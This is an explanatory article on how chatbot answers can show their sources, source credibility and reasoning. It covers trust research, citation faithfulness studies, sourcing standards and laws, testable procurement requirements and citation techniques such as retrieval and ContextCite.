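# How people can see the sources, credibility and reasoning behind a language model's answers

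## What a reader needs to know before relying on an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text. People use chatbots built on LLMs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up facts, get advice and settle practical questions. The answers read fluently even when they are wrong, so researchers and designers have looked for ways to show people the sources behind an answer, how credible those sources are, and the reasoning that leads from them to the conclusion.

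Suppose someone asks a chatbot when applications for a grant close, and it answers, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday," an example invented by Biswas and Lin (2026) in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*. The reader cannot tell which document the answer rests on, even though it sounds well sourced, because the agency may have published a notice every year for a decade. The reader also cannot tell whether the document is credible, since it could be the agency's own page or a forum post quoting an old notice. Nor can the reader see how the model got the date. The notice may say "Friday", or it may allow ten working days from publication, in which case the model may have worked out the date itself and missed a public holiday.

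Chatbot answers often appeal to authority without giving a web address. Biswas and Lin searched 368,644 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. They found language that invokes research, reports, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers and a written-out web address in 1.33%, a ratio of 24 to 1. Their detector matches word patterns, and in a small manual check about two thirds of its hits were real. Correcting for this lowers the ratio to somewhere between 10 and 20 to 1. The gap on people's screens was probably smaller still, because the released records do not preserve everything the original pages displayed.

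### Where the text comes from

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts in tiny steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Further training makes the model more likely to produce outputs that human or automatic graders score highly.

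Training does not store documents for the model to consult later. Every document adjusts the same shared set of numbers. If a deadline appeared on three hundred web pages and the model outputs "Friday", no record links that word to any one of those pages. Researchers can estimate which training documents influenced an output most, but this gives them a ranking of many documents rather than a source. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes the user of such a system as facing a "source barrier", with little choice but to trust the model. The phrase "according to the agency's official notice" does not remove this barrier. A model with no access to any notice can produce those words, because sentences about deadlines often begin that way.

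In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a test system in which a keyword search picks five passages of about a hundred tokens each. The program numbers the passages and pastes them into the prompt, with instructions to answer only from them and to end every sentence with the number of exactly one passage.

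The passages become part of the text that the model continues, but the model still uses its parameters to predict each token. So "Friday" may come from the notice in the prompt, from the parameters, or from both. In a system like Khan and Bhuyan's, the model also predicts the citation number at the end of the sentence, so the number isn't a record of what the model used, even though it looks like one.

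### Trust and reliance

Most of the terms for how readers respond to a model's answers predate chatbots. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed decades of work on pilots, ship's crews and plant operators. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output, which, unlike trust, an observer can see.

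Whether people check a chatbot's answers can depend on more than how much they trust it. A grant applicant may trust the chatbot but still look up the deadline because missing the grant would be expensive, while another may distrust it but file by its date because there is no time to look. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 frequent chatbot users how far they generally trust the answers and whether they double-check before acting. About 37% agreed that they trust the answers and 67% said that they double-check, but the correlation between the two was 0.01. The survey used only one question to measure each, most respondents were students, many of them in computing or engineering, and people may overstate how diligently they check. The results rule out a strong link in this group, but not a weak one. Asked what would let them feel confident without double-checking, respondents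 most often requested sources.

Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust," though a company with a product to sell may be tempted to aim for greater trust. They give one case of too much trust and one of too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them.

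Trust that is right on average may still be of little use. Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of deadlines right and a user is 80% confident in each one. The user's confidence matches the chatbot's overall accuracy, but the user still can't tell which deadlines are wrong. Their trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates the cases where the system is capable from those where it is not.

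Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, for each decision. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Reducing over-reliance does not guarantee better decisions, because users may also start rejecting advice that is right. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A user who accepts them all decides correctly 80 times. If a warning then makes the user reject 30 answers, ten wrong and twenty right, over-reliance falls from 20 cases to 10, but correct decisions also fall, from 80 to 70. Measures of appropriate reliance therefore have to count both kinds of mistake. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar result in a test of three interventions, which all reduced over-reliance in at least some configurations but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

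### Observability

To tell good answers from bad ones, people need to see some of what is behind them. This is usually called observability. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term in control theory, where a system is observable if an engineer can work out its internal state from its outputs. Researchers who study people working with automation gave the term a different meaning, which takes into account the person using the system.

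Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collected questions airline pilots ask about their cockpits, among them "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" The relevant data were often on the instrument panel, as small labels showing the autopilot's mode, but crews mostly missed them. They discovered their misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend, and by then there might not be enough time to recover. Woods and Sarter therefore distinguished data availability, which means only that the data exist somewhere in some form, from observability, which concerns the mental work a person must do to get meaning out of them. The critical test of a display is whether it helps people notice things they weren't looking for.

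Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, paired observability with directability, the user's ability to redirect what the machine is doing. McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, turned both ideas into draft requirements for military systems. These requirements were the groundwork for a later guide from MITRE, a US non-profit that advises the government. Under the heading of trust, McDermott and colleagues also ask for information on where a diagnosis comes from and how credible an alert is, which is close to what a chatbot user needs.

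For an LLM, observability is how much a person can see of the information sources and steps behind what the system outputs or does. The distinction from the cockpit applies here too. Forty links at the foot of an answer make data available, but the reader has far less work to do if a link opens this year's notice at the line with the date. The timing problem also applies, since an applicant who learns from a rejection letter that the date was wrong has no time left to recover.

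### Four questions about a source

People who ask whether an answer has a source may want to know whether there is a source they can look at, whether it supports the claim, whether the model used it, or whether it is credible. In the deadline example, the answer to any one of these questions can be no while the answers to the other three are yes.

Suppose first that the system retrieved this year's notice, the notice gives Friday as the deadline, and the model took the date from it, but the screen shows no link. The answer is properly sourced, but the reader can't open the source to check it. It would be worse if the notice didn't exist, because the other questions about it would then not apply. Biswas and Lin mention *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting court decisions that an AI system had invented.

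Now the answer includes the link. The notice is genuine and the model did draw on it, but the notice gives Friday as the last day to send questions to the agency and Monday as the application deadline. Citation support fails here because the passage neither states nor implies the claim attached to it. Khan and Bhuyan observe that most evaluations of citations measure only citation support.

The third failure is harder to picture because nothing on the screen looks wrong. The link works, the notice is the agency's own, and it does set the deadline on Friday. But the model generated "Friday" from its parameters, which reflect last year's Friday deadline, and attached the notice afterwards because it matched. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the term "citation faithfulness" for what is missing here, the answer's causal dependence on the cited document. In its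 example, a model can already answer from its parameters that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then cites a document that happens to agree. This year's applicant gets the right deadline, but the same system may well output "Friday" again next year, when the notice has changed.

Khan and Bhuyan tested for unfaithful citing by letting a model answer a question and cite a passage, then copying four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and running the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. After the researchers pasted four words into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt. Citations moved for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, and for 3% on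 a set with passages from the web. The model was small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters. The figures measure how easily a few matching words can move a citation, which is a sign of unfaithful citing, but they don't measure how often it happens when nobody has altered the passages.

A reader also needs to know whether the source is credible, because an answer can be wrong even when its citation is supported and faithful. For example, the link may lead to a page headed "Official notice" that gives Friday as the deadline, and the model may really have taken the date from that page. But if the page belongs to a consultancy that copied the notice in spring and missed the extension to Monday, the applicant still has the wrong date.

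Some of the four questions are easier for a reader to answer than others. A reader can open the link to see whether the source exists, then read it to see whether it supports the claim. To judge the source's credibility, the reader needs to know where the page comes from and how current it is. No reader can tell from the screen whether the model used the source, because finding that out takes experiments on the model like Khan and Bhuyan's. Even good answers to all four questions would not prove the claim, since agencies sometimes misprint dates.

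### Two expectations

Showing people the evidence behind an answer could affect them in two ways. They might use it to catch errors, and so accept wrong answers less often and right answers at least as often as before. Or the mere presence of evidence might make every answer more persuasive, so that people accept more answers, including wrong ones. Because people could accept more right answers in either case, a study can only distinguish the two effects by measuring how often people accept wrong answers that come with evidence.

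Some experiments suggest that evidence readers can check helps them judge a model's answers. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) presents a chatbot for data analysis whose citations open the analytic steps behind a claim. Compared with people who got no explanation, people with these citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate. In the user study of *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against reference documents. Those who got a handful of retrieved passages worked faster than those with the full document, at comparable quality. Those who got an LLM's explanation of whether the claim was supported were also quick, but they relied on it too heavily and were less accurate. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations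 raised reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike, while sources that people could verify reduced over-reliance. The kind of evidence matters because a passage from a document gives the reader something independent of the model, whereas an LLM's explanation is more model output.

Other results fit the persuasion explanation better. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of doctors judging written dermatology cases, concludes that a citation meant to encourage scrutiny can become a substitute for it. The evidence is thin because the analysis of when doctors resisted the model's advice covered only 48 decisions, and the researchers rated how well the citations supported the advice instead of assigning good and bad citations at random. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues ran a much larger experiment,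 with 5,151 participants. Labels showing sources or confidence had a small effect on people's first impressions of an answer, and the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. This is only partly reassuring, because a grant applicant has to act before learning whether the answer is correct.

A source link may help some readers catch an error while making others more likely to accept it. Suppose an answer gives a deadline as Friday, but the source says Monday. Without a link, 60 of 100 people accept the answer. With a link, 20 people open it, see the correct date and reject the answer. The other 80 don't open it, but seeing the link raises their acceptance rate from 60% to 75%, so 60 people still accept the wrong date. An experimenter who compared only the totals would report that the link had no effect.

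## Turning standards and laws into requirements that can be tested

People can test whether a chatbot shows its sources well only after someone has written down what it must show. Engineers write this down as requirements, which by convention use the word "shall" for anything the system must do. A requirement is testable if the builder and the buyer can examine the same system and agree on whether it passes. Most published standards and laws on sources and reasoning aren't specific enough to test this way, so whoever builds or buys a system has to add the missing detail.

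### General requirements from MITRE

The 2017 draft requirements grew into a full guide, the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018). It sorts advice from automation research into ten themes and rewrites it as "shall" statements. McDermott and colleagues note that plenty of advice already existed but designers of working systems rarely used it. The guide covers systems from autonomous vehicles to digital assistants and predates ChatGPT by about four years, so none of it is specific to LLMs.

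The guide defines a system as observable when people can see as much as they need of the information sources and calculations behind its recommendations and predictions. In the guide, "calibrated trust" means that people understand when to trust the system, and how much, in the situation at hand. To help them, the system should show its sources, how credible or uncertain those sources are, and the limits of the technology.

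Five of the "shall" statements bear directly on a chatbot. In paraphrase, the system shall:

- let the user view its information sources, so that they can judge how reliable those are
- show how certain the information and its sources are
- give details of when the information last changed
- give insight into how it made its calculations, predictions or recommendations
- convey the assumptions behind its calculations or algorithms

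Other statements require intermediate results in a form people can follow, and the system's past performance in particular conditions. The guide gives the example of a targeting system that is 98% accurate in dry weather and 93% accurate in rain. A system should also tell users what it left out, as when a cockpit assistant recommends a flight path and tells the pilot that it did not consider the wind. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a grant deadline as Friday could show the date of the notice and the count of ten working days, and warn that it had not checked for public holidays.

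McDermott and colleagues call their requirements evidence-based, and they give the number of the source article for most of the statements. Of the five above, the three on the last update, insight into recommendations, and assumptions have no article number. These may well be sensible, but a designer who adopts them is relying on the guide writers' judgement rather than on a cited study.

The general statements are also hard to test, as McDermott and colleagues acknowledge. A traditional requirement contains one statement that an evaluator can check cleanly, whereas theirs often combine several ideas. Some also contradict each other, because no single system should meet them all. For example, a developer could claim to have met "Insight into how it made recommendations" with either a one-line reason or a link to a technical paper.

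### Asking users what they need

The guide's remedy is to interview people who do the job the system will support. Each interview takes about 90 minutes, and the team should interview at least three to five people in every role so that one person's experience doesn't skew the results. The interviewers describe the planned system, ask which tasks are hardest, and then spend most of the time on specific incidents. They might ask about a time when the person was confused about what a system was doing, or about conditions in which it tends to give unreliable information. Afterwards the team sorts the remarks by theme. It can then use details from the interviews to fill in a general requirement, or build requirements from the remarks themselves.

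In interviews for an Army planning tool, one person wanted to be able to check facts before the tool generated orders. The team turned this into a "user story", a sentence that states who wants what and why. In this story, a planner wants access to the sources behind tasking orders, whether a person or a computer entered the information. In another, a planner wants to know whether a GPS position came from military-grade or commercial-grade equipment, because this affects how likely an error is. That is much more useful to a designer than "view information sources", because it names the property of the source that matters to the planner's decision. Interviews with grant applicants might find that they most need to see the year of the notice.

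Tailoring a general requirement to a particular system makes some features easy to test. For a robotic telescope, the requirement that operators can redirect the automation becomes a requirement that they can change the scan pattern, which anyone can check by trying it. Requirements about sources are harder to test because a link can exist and still lead to the wrong passage, and the guide doesn't set thresholds for such cases. Its evaluation method is another interview, in which users rate the system's observability as high, medium or low and point out gaps. A 2017 trial on a prototype for commanding unmanned vehicles found that a progress bar made the software's current step easy to see, but that some manoeuvres started automatically and users had to investigate why. Such interviews are a good way to find problems, but they would not settle a dispute about whether a developer had delivered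 what the contract asked for.

### Requirements on reasoning

A team from MITRE met the testing problem again when it evaluated research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The Communicating with Computers programme paid for systems that collaborated with people on open-ended tasks, such as writing stories and exploring the biology of cancer. These tasks had no single right answer, so Kozierok, Aberdeen and colleagues (2021), in *Hallmarks of Human-Machine Collaboration*, listed features that an evaluator could observe. Five of them come under the heading "Provision of Rationale":

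- The machine can output a readable trace of its processes, detailed enough for evaluators.
- It provides information about the sources and methods it used to generate a response.
- It gives reasons that make sense to the human partner.
- It answers questions about its reasoning, sources or methods.
- The human partner knows when to trust its responses.

An LLM can easily give reasons that make sense, because it is good at producing plausible text. Those reasons may still be a justification generated after the answer was fixed. Information about the sources and methods the model actually used is much harder to get, for the same reason that citation faithfulness is hard to check. The last item on the list describes the user, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the software.

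The programme's evaluators counted in logs how often a system showed or missed a feature, surveyed people who had worked with the system, and sometimes asked outsiders to judge the results. Counting matters most for a requirement because it gives a rate, for which a pass mark can be set.

In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), from two US national laboratories and Virginia Tech, define four levels for each of five qualities of an AI system. Developers can use the levels to specify requirements and track progress. At level 2 for transparency, users can form a rough idea of how the system produced an output. At level 4, they have an accurate picture, and the system communicates the rationale behind its outputs. The level to aim for depends on the task, because an analyst working on nuclear proliferation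 needs a higher level than a curious student.

Steinmetz and colleagues consider level 4 aspirational for most AI systems, and say that claiming level 4 transparency requires tests with end users. They add that LLM explanations often come after the fact and don't match the process that produced the output. For some tasks, high transparency may need an understanding of a model's inner workings that current research is approaching but hasn't reached. A developer may therefore be unable to fulfill a contract that requires level 4 transparency from an LLM.

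### Rules for intelligence analysts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, has had rules on how they cite sources since at least 2007. Its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, also known as Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206, requires analysts to add a numbered citation whenever a report refers directly to a source, for instance with "according to", and whenever a judgement, estimate or confidence level depends on one.

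Under this rule, if the chatbot wrote "According to the agency's official notice", it would also have to give the notice's publisher, title and date, any page number, and an identifier precise enough for the reader to find it. It would also have to briefly describe anything that affects the source's quality, such as its age, possible bias or the risk of deception. Analysts should cite the most original suitable source, which would usually rule out a consultancy's copy of the notice.

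ODNI also discourages long lists of sources. Analysts may add background references, but not merely to show how widely they searched, so putting forty links at the end of a chatbot's answer would be a poor way to comply. When a source can change, as a web page can, the agency normally has to keep a record of it for at least a year. Chatbot developers should do the same. Otherwise, if a funding agency edited its notice after a chatbot had used it, nobody could tell whether the answer had been right when the chatbot gave it.

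A companion directive, ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), covers reasoning and uncertainty. It requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. If an argument depends on an assumption, they should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. The directive also defines words for likelihood as probability ranges, so "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts must distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence, and may not state both in the same sentence.

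A chatbot that followed these standards might state its assumption so that the applicant can check it: "The notice allows ten working days from publication. Applications close on Friday, assuming none of those days is a public holiday. If one is, they close on Monday."

Officials and other customers of the agencies read these reports, and analysts remove the sourcing before they release a report to the public. Each agency must review its own reports against the standards. ODNI monitors compliance with the sourcing rules, reviews reports from across the agencies, and prepares the findings for Congress.

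The rules assume an author who knows which sources a judgement depends on. Analysts can keep notes, and a reviewer can ask them what they relied on. An LLM has no such knowledge to report, so a developer who pasted ICD 206 into a prompt might get correctly formatted citations without learning which sources the answers depend on. According to Federal News Network, a later ODNI standard, signed in December 2024, sets out how agencies must cite publicly and commercially available information, including AI-powered services.

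### Rules for products

In medicine and in European law, the duty falls on the software's maker. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that gives recommendations to clinicians. To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. It must also meet other conditions, such as not analysing medical images. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the independent review condition is in the statute itself.

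FDA guidance has asked developers to describe in plain language their software's inputs, its logic, and the data and studies that support it. These descriptions are for clinicians, and a chatbot that advises patients can't use the exemption from medical device regulation. The developer first judges whether its software qualifies. If the FDA decides it doesn't, the software counts as a medical device and may need the agency's review before it goes on sale.

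The condition concerns what a clinician can review and what the maker intends. It sets no minimum for how many clinicians actually do the review. Software that clearly explains its reasoning could therefore qualify even if busy doctors never open the explanation.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those for recruitment. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the employer receives this information, but Article 13 does not require anyone to pass it on to the applicants. The article also contains no requirement to cite sources for individual claims.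 For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider assesses its own compliance before sale, and national authorities can investigate afterwards.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied Article 13 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Providers can find the date that binds them in the consolidated text of the Act. An ordinary chatbot that answers questions about grants or holiday entitlement would usually fall outside the article.

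### A chatbot built from requirements

Axetorn, Edholm and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing trust requirements*, turned interview findings into "shall" statements and then built a working chatbot that answers employees' questions about human-resources policy and their own employment records. They interviewed six employees of a multinational company for about an hour each and held a two-day workshop with five of the company's AI experts. All six employees considered reliability the most important factor in trusting such a tool. One said they would rate their trust at 8 or 9 out of 10 if the answers mentioned their sources. The experts preferred that the chatbot give no answer rather than a wrong one.

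The resulting reliability requirement is that the system must give accurate, consistent answers with citations that users can verify, and must refuse to answer when it has low confidence or finds nothing relevant. The transparency requirement is that the system must communicate its limitations and where its answers come from. Other requirements cover data protection, bias, where the company's data goes, and support and training for staff.

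For a policy question, the program retrieves six passages and an LLM scores each one for relevance from 0 to 1. The program discards passages that score below 0.6 and refuses to answer if none are left. Otherwise, the LLM writes an answer from the remaining passages, giving the titles and sections of the documents. The program then prompts the LLM to check the answer against five yes-or-no questions, and the LLM can send the answer back for revision up to three times. The LLM was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, which was already old when the study came out.

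The researchers tested the policy part of the system on 14 invented documents and had another LLM, GPT-4.1, grade the answers. One grade, which they call "faithfulness", was the share of an answer's claims that agreed with the retrieved text. This is closer to citation support, since it doesn't measure whether the model used the text. Average faithfulness was between 0.82 and 1.00 on each of ten simple questions, and between 0.88 and 0.98 on each of seven broader ones. Rewording a question could lower the scores. For "How many vacation days do I get?", the grade for how directly the answers addressed the question fell from 0.86 to 0.65 once the researchers included nine rephrasings.

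Five of the six employees returned to judge the result. Four said they would use a tool like this if it stayed accurate, and the fifth wanted more development and testing. Several liked the citations but wanted links. Two asked for a notice stating what the chatbot can and can't do, where its data comes from and when it was last updated. The transparency requirement was for the system to communicate its limitations from the start, and Axetorn and colleagues acknowledge that their design did not fully meet it.

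The paper's abstract reports that 9 of 11 participants endorsed the chatbot as ready for use and that scores were at least 0.86. But the body describes only the five evaluation interviews and reports scores below 0.86, including one of 0.816.

A bigger problem is that the requirements have no pass mark. "Accurate, consistent responses" could describe a system that gets 80% of its claims right or one that gets 99% right, so the tests could not have shown that the chatbot failed. The researchers didn't score the six questions that the documents couldn't answer, so there is no measured refusal rate, even though refusal was central to the reliability requirement. They also showed the interviewees the correct answers next to the chatbot's. This may have helped people comment on the design, but it means we don't know whether they would have noticed a wrong answer by themselves. The researchers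 didn't compare the chatbot with a simpler system or check systematically for wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had graded as right.

The chatbot was designed to tell users when the information they wanted was missing, but it did not do so reliably. The employment records held annual salaries, and when asked for a monthly salary, the chatbot sometimes gave the annual figure without saying so. The average grade for correctness on that question was 0.64.

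In another case the grader gave an answer about vacation days only 0.50 for relevance because it named its source, which the grader treated as superfluous. A developer who tuned the chatbot to raise this score would end up removing the required citations. Anyone choosing a metric for a requirement should therefore check that a few obviously good answers pass it.

### Rewriting "the system shall provide sources"

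Suppose a funding agency commissions a chatbot that will answer applicants' questions, and the contract says, "The system shall provide sources." The developer can meet this requirement by putting any link under every answer. To get better sources, the agency has to decide what needs a source, how often the system must source it correctly, which questions to test it on and what counts as failure.

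The agency's contract for the chatbot should require a source for each claim, meaning the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. "Applications close on Friday and need two referees" contains two claims. If the contract required only one source per answer, a link to a page about referees would satisfy it, even if the page didn't mention the deadline. Greetings and general encouragement don't need sources, so the agency can limit the rule to claims about deadlines, eligibility, amounts and procedures. If the chatbot works out a date from a rule, it should link to the rule and show the calculation.

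The threshold depends on how much harm a mistake can do. An applicant who reads a slightly inaccurate description of a form may lose ten minutes, but one who gets the wrong deadline may lose the grant. It therefore makes sense to set one limit for claims in general and a much stricter one for deadlines.

The agency could build a test set of 250 questions from real enquiries and withhold it from the developer. The agency's documents would contain answers to 200 of these questions, including 100 about deadlines, but not to the other 50. The document collection should include last year's notices, because the chatbot will encounter outdated pages in real use. Two people would check each claim in the chatbot's answers against the passage it links to, and a third would settle disagreements. Automatic citation metrics could replace some of this checking if their results match the human checkers'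 judgments closely enough.

The requirement now reads:

> Each claim about a deadline, eligibility, an amount or a procedure shall have a link that opens a current official document at a passage that states or implies the claim. In a test of 250 questions that the developer has not seen, at least 95% of these claims shall have such a link. The system shall answer at least 180 of the 200 questions that are answerable from the documents and decline at least 45 of the other 50. It fails if it misses any of these minimums or gives any deadline that differs from the one in the current notice.

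The minimum number of answers stops a chatbot from passing by refusing every difficult question. The separate rule on deadlines stops it from making up for a few wrong dates by padding its answers with easy, well-supported claims that raise the percentage.

A hypothetical chatbot answers 230 of the 250 questions and puts at least one working link in every answer. The 230 answers contain 600 claims that need a source.

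| Check | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one working link (the original wording) | 230 of 230 | None stated | Pass |
| Claims with a link to a current passage that supports them | 480 of 600 (80%) | At least 95% | Fail |
| Answerable questions that it answers | 200 of 200 | At least 180 | Pass |
| Unanswerable questions that it declines | 20 of 50 | At least 45 | Fail |
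| Wrong deadlines | 6 of 100 | 0 | Fail |

Of the 120 claims that fail, 50 have no link, 10 link to the agency's home page, 40 link to a passage on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim, and 20 link to last year's notice. The original requirement would have missed all of these failures. The developer can also use the breakdown to decide where to start, because links to outdated notices need a different fix from missing links.

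The chatbot could pass the new test and still sometimes give a wrong deadline. If it made no mistakes on 100 deadline questions, its true error rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, the agency would need the chatbot to answer about 300 deadline questions without an error.

The new requirement also doesn't test citation faithfulness, so a chatbot could pass without having used the notices it links to. The agency could test for this by changing the date in a private copy of a notice and checking whether the answer changes too.

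### The limits of a requirement

Developers are more likely to build a feature if the contract requires it, because under time pressure they tend to leave out whatever it doesn't mention. An agency that has specified links to passages can also refuse to pay for links to home pages. The test lets the agency find the six wrong deadlines before applicants do.

If a chatbot supports only 80% of its claims, the developer has to change it to meet the contract's 95% threshold, and the change may have drawbacks. Suppose the developer adds an automatic check that removes 90 of the 120 unsupported claims but also removes 40 supported ones by mistake. The chatbot is left with 440 supported claims and 30 unsupported ones, or about 94%, still too low. A stricter check might reach 95%, but it would remove more supported claims and might leave the chatbot with fewer than 180 answers. The agency may then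 have to restrict the chatbot to topics it handles well, accept a lower threshold, or not launch it.

Requirements to show a model's reasoning are riskier because developers can easily appear to comply. If a contract requires an explanation for every answer but includes no way to test whether the explanation matches the process that produced the answer, the developer can deliver fluent after-the-fact justifications. Applicants might then trust the chatbot more without having better grounds for it. Until such a test exists, the agency would do better to ask for things people can check, such as the passage, the rule and the calculation.

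A requirement on the software also can't make people look at any of this. Even if all 600 claims had perfect links, applicants might open none of them. The agency could extend the acceptance test to people by showing applicants a mix of right and wrong answers and setting limits on how often they accept wrong ones and reject right ones. The developer could improve its result by redesigning the screen, but it can't control how much time applicants have left before the Friday deadline.

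## Linking each claim to a source

A contract can require a link for every claim, but the developer still has to choose how the system produces those links. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a hospital's chatbot about taking ibuprofen. The chatbot answers that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding and links to a page in the hospital's drug guide that supports this claim. But many other web pages carry the same warning, so the model may have generated it from its parameters and then cited a page that happened to match.

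*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "corroborative" sources, which support a statement, from "contributive" sources, which caused the model to generate it. If the model recalled the warning from training, the page in the drug guide is corroborative but not contributive. But if the guide says that ibuprofen gel is unlikely to affect warfarin, and the chatbot concludes from this that ibuprofen is safe, the page caused the answer without supporting it.

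The patient mainly needs a page that supports the warning. The pharmacist who maintains the guide also needs to know whether changing it will change the chatbot's answers, which will happen only if the chatbot bases them on the guide.

### Retrieving passages and citing them

Many leading systems retrieve passages from a collection of documents, number them, and have the model cite the numbers as it answers a question. The program then turns the numbers into links. Some systems divide the work into more steps. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* describes how Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for this purpose, first predicts which passages are relevant, then predicts which ones to cite, then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it with them.

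The basic version needs only a search and a longer prompt. It also makes invented sources easy to catch. If the prompt contains five passages, the program can reject a citation to passage 7.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) found in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* that retrieval improved citations more than anything else they tried. They compared citations with a list of correct ones and combined precision and recall into one score. On FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking, retrieval raised the score from 27% to 77% for models that cite while writing.

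A link made this way proves only that the passage was in the prompt when the model wrote the answer, not that the passage supports the claim or that the model used it.

### Writing first and searching afterwards

The system can also look for sources after the model has written its answer. The program splits the answer into claims, searches for a passage that matches each one, and attaches the best match. *SAFE* (2025) describes versions in which the model also edits the answer if the evidence shows that it needs changing. This approach requires a search for every claim, and usually another model call to compare the claim with what the search found.

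These links can show that a passage supports a claim, but not that the model based the claim on it, because the passage wasn't in the prompt when the model wrote the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* therefore calls such citations unfaithful by design. Searching for support also favors pages that agree with the claim, even if it's wrong. If the chatbot wrongly answers that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a web search may well find a page that makes the same mistake.

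Saxena and colleagues nevertheless recommend writing the answer first and then searching for sources for most high-stakes uses. On ALCE, a set of open-ended questions, their most elaborate method for citing afterwards scored 42% for citation correctness, against 21% for the most elaborate method that cites while writing. Two library experts also judged that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers with citations added during writing. On FEVER, citing while writing did better, with 94% correctness against 75% for citing afterwards.

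The paper also compares "coverage", but these figures are hard to interpret. It defines coverage almost exactly as it defines recall, the share of correct citations that a system finds. The system must have found at least 89% of the correct citations to score 94%, yet the paper reports its coverage as 27%. Most of the tests used a model with eight billion parameters. The recommendation is only about support, so it would suit the patient better than the pharmacist.

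### Answering only from quoted passages

A stricter approach is to have the model select passages from sources instead of writing its own text. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes VerbatimRAG, open-source software that retrieves documents and returns only excerpts copied word for word. A program can confirm each excerpt by searching for it in the document, which takes almost no computation.

A link to a quoted excerpt proves that the document contains those exact words, but not that the excerpt is a fair answer. Suppose a drug guide says, "Ibuprofen gel is unlikely to affect warfarin. Tablets raise the risk of bleeding." A patient who asks about tablets and sees only the first sentence is dangerously misled, even though the quotation is accurate. An answer made only of excerpts also can't combine facts from two documents into a new conclusion or give a date that has to be worked out from a rule.

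A compromise is to choose the evidence first and then write from it. *LAQuer* (2025) describes a system that highlights relevant excerpts, groups them by the sentence they will support, and then writes each sentence from its group and the sentences before it. This takes several steps instead of one, but it gives the reader a link to a few words rather than a whole document. Because the system chooses the excerpts before writing, they can influence the wording. The model can still add details that the excerpts don't contain, since it also draws on what it learned in training.

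### Measuring which passages changed the answer

To find out what caused a statement, an engineer can remove parts of the prompt and see whether the model would still generate it. ContextCite does this for any statement in a finished answer. It needs the question, the passages, the answer and the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text. The procedure is:

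1. Split the passages into sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of them, about half on average, and compute the probability *p* that the model would generate the original statement from what remains. Repeat this with different selections, for example 32 times.
3. Convert each probability to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts this number from which sentences were present. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

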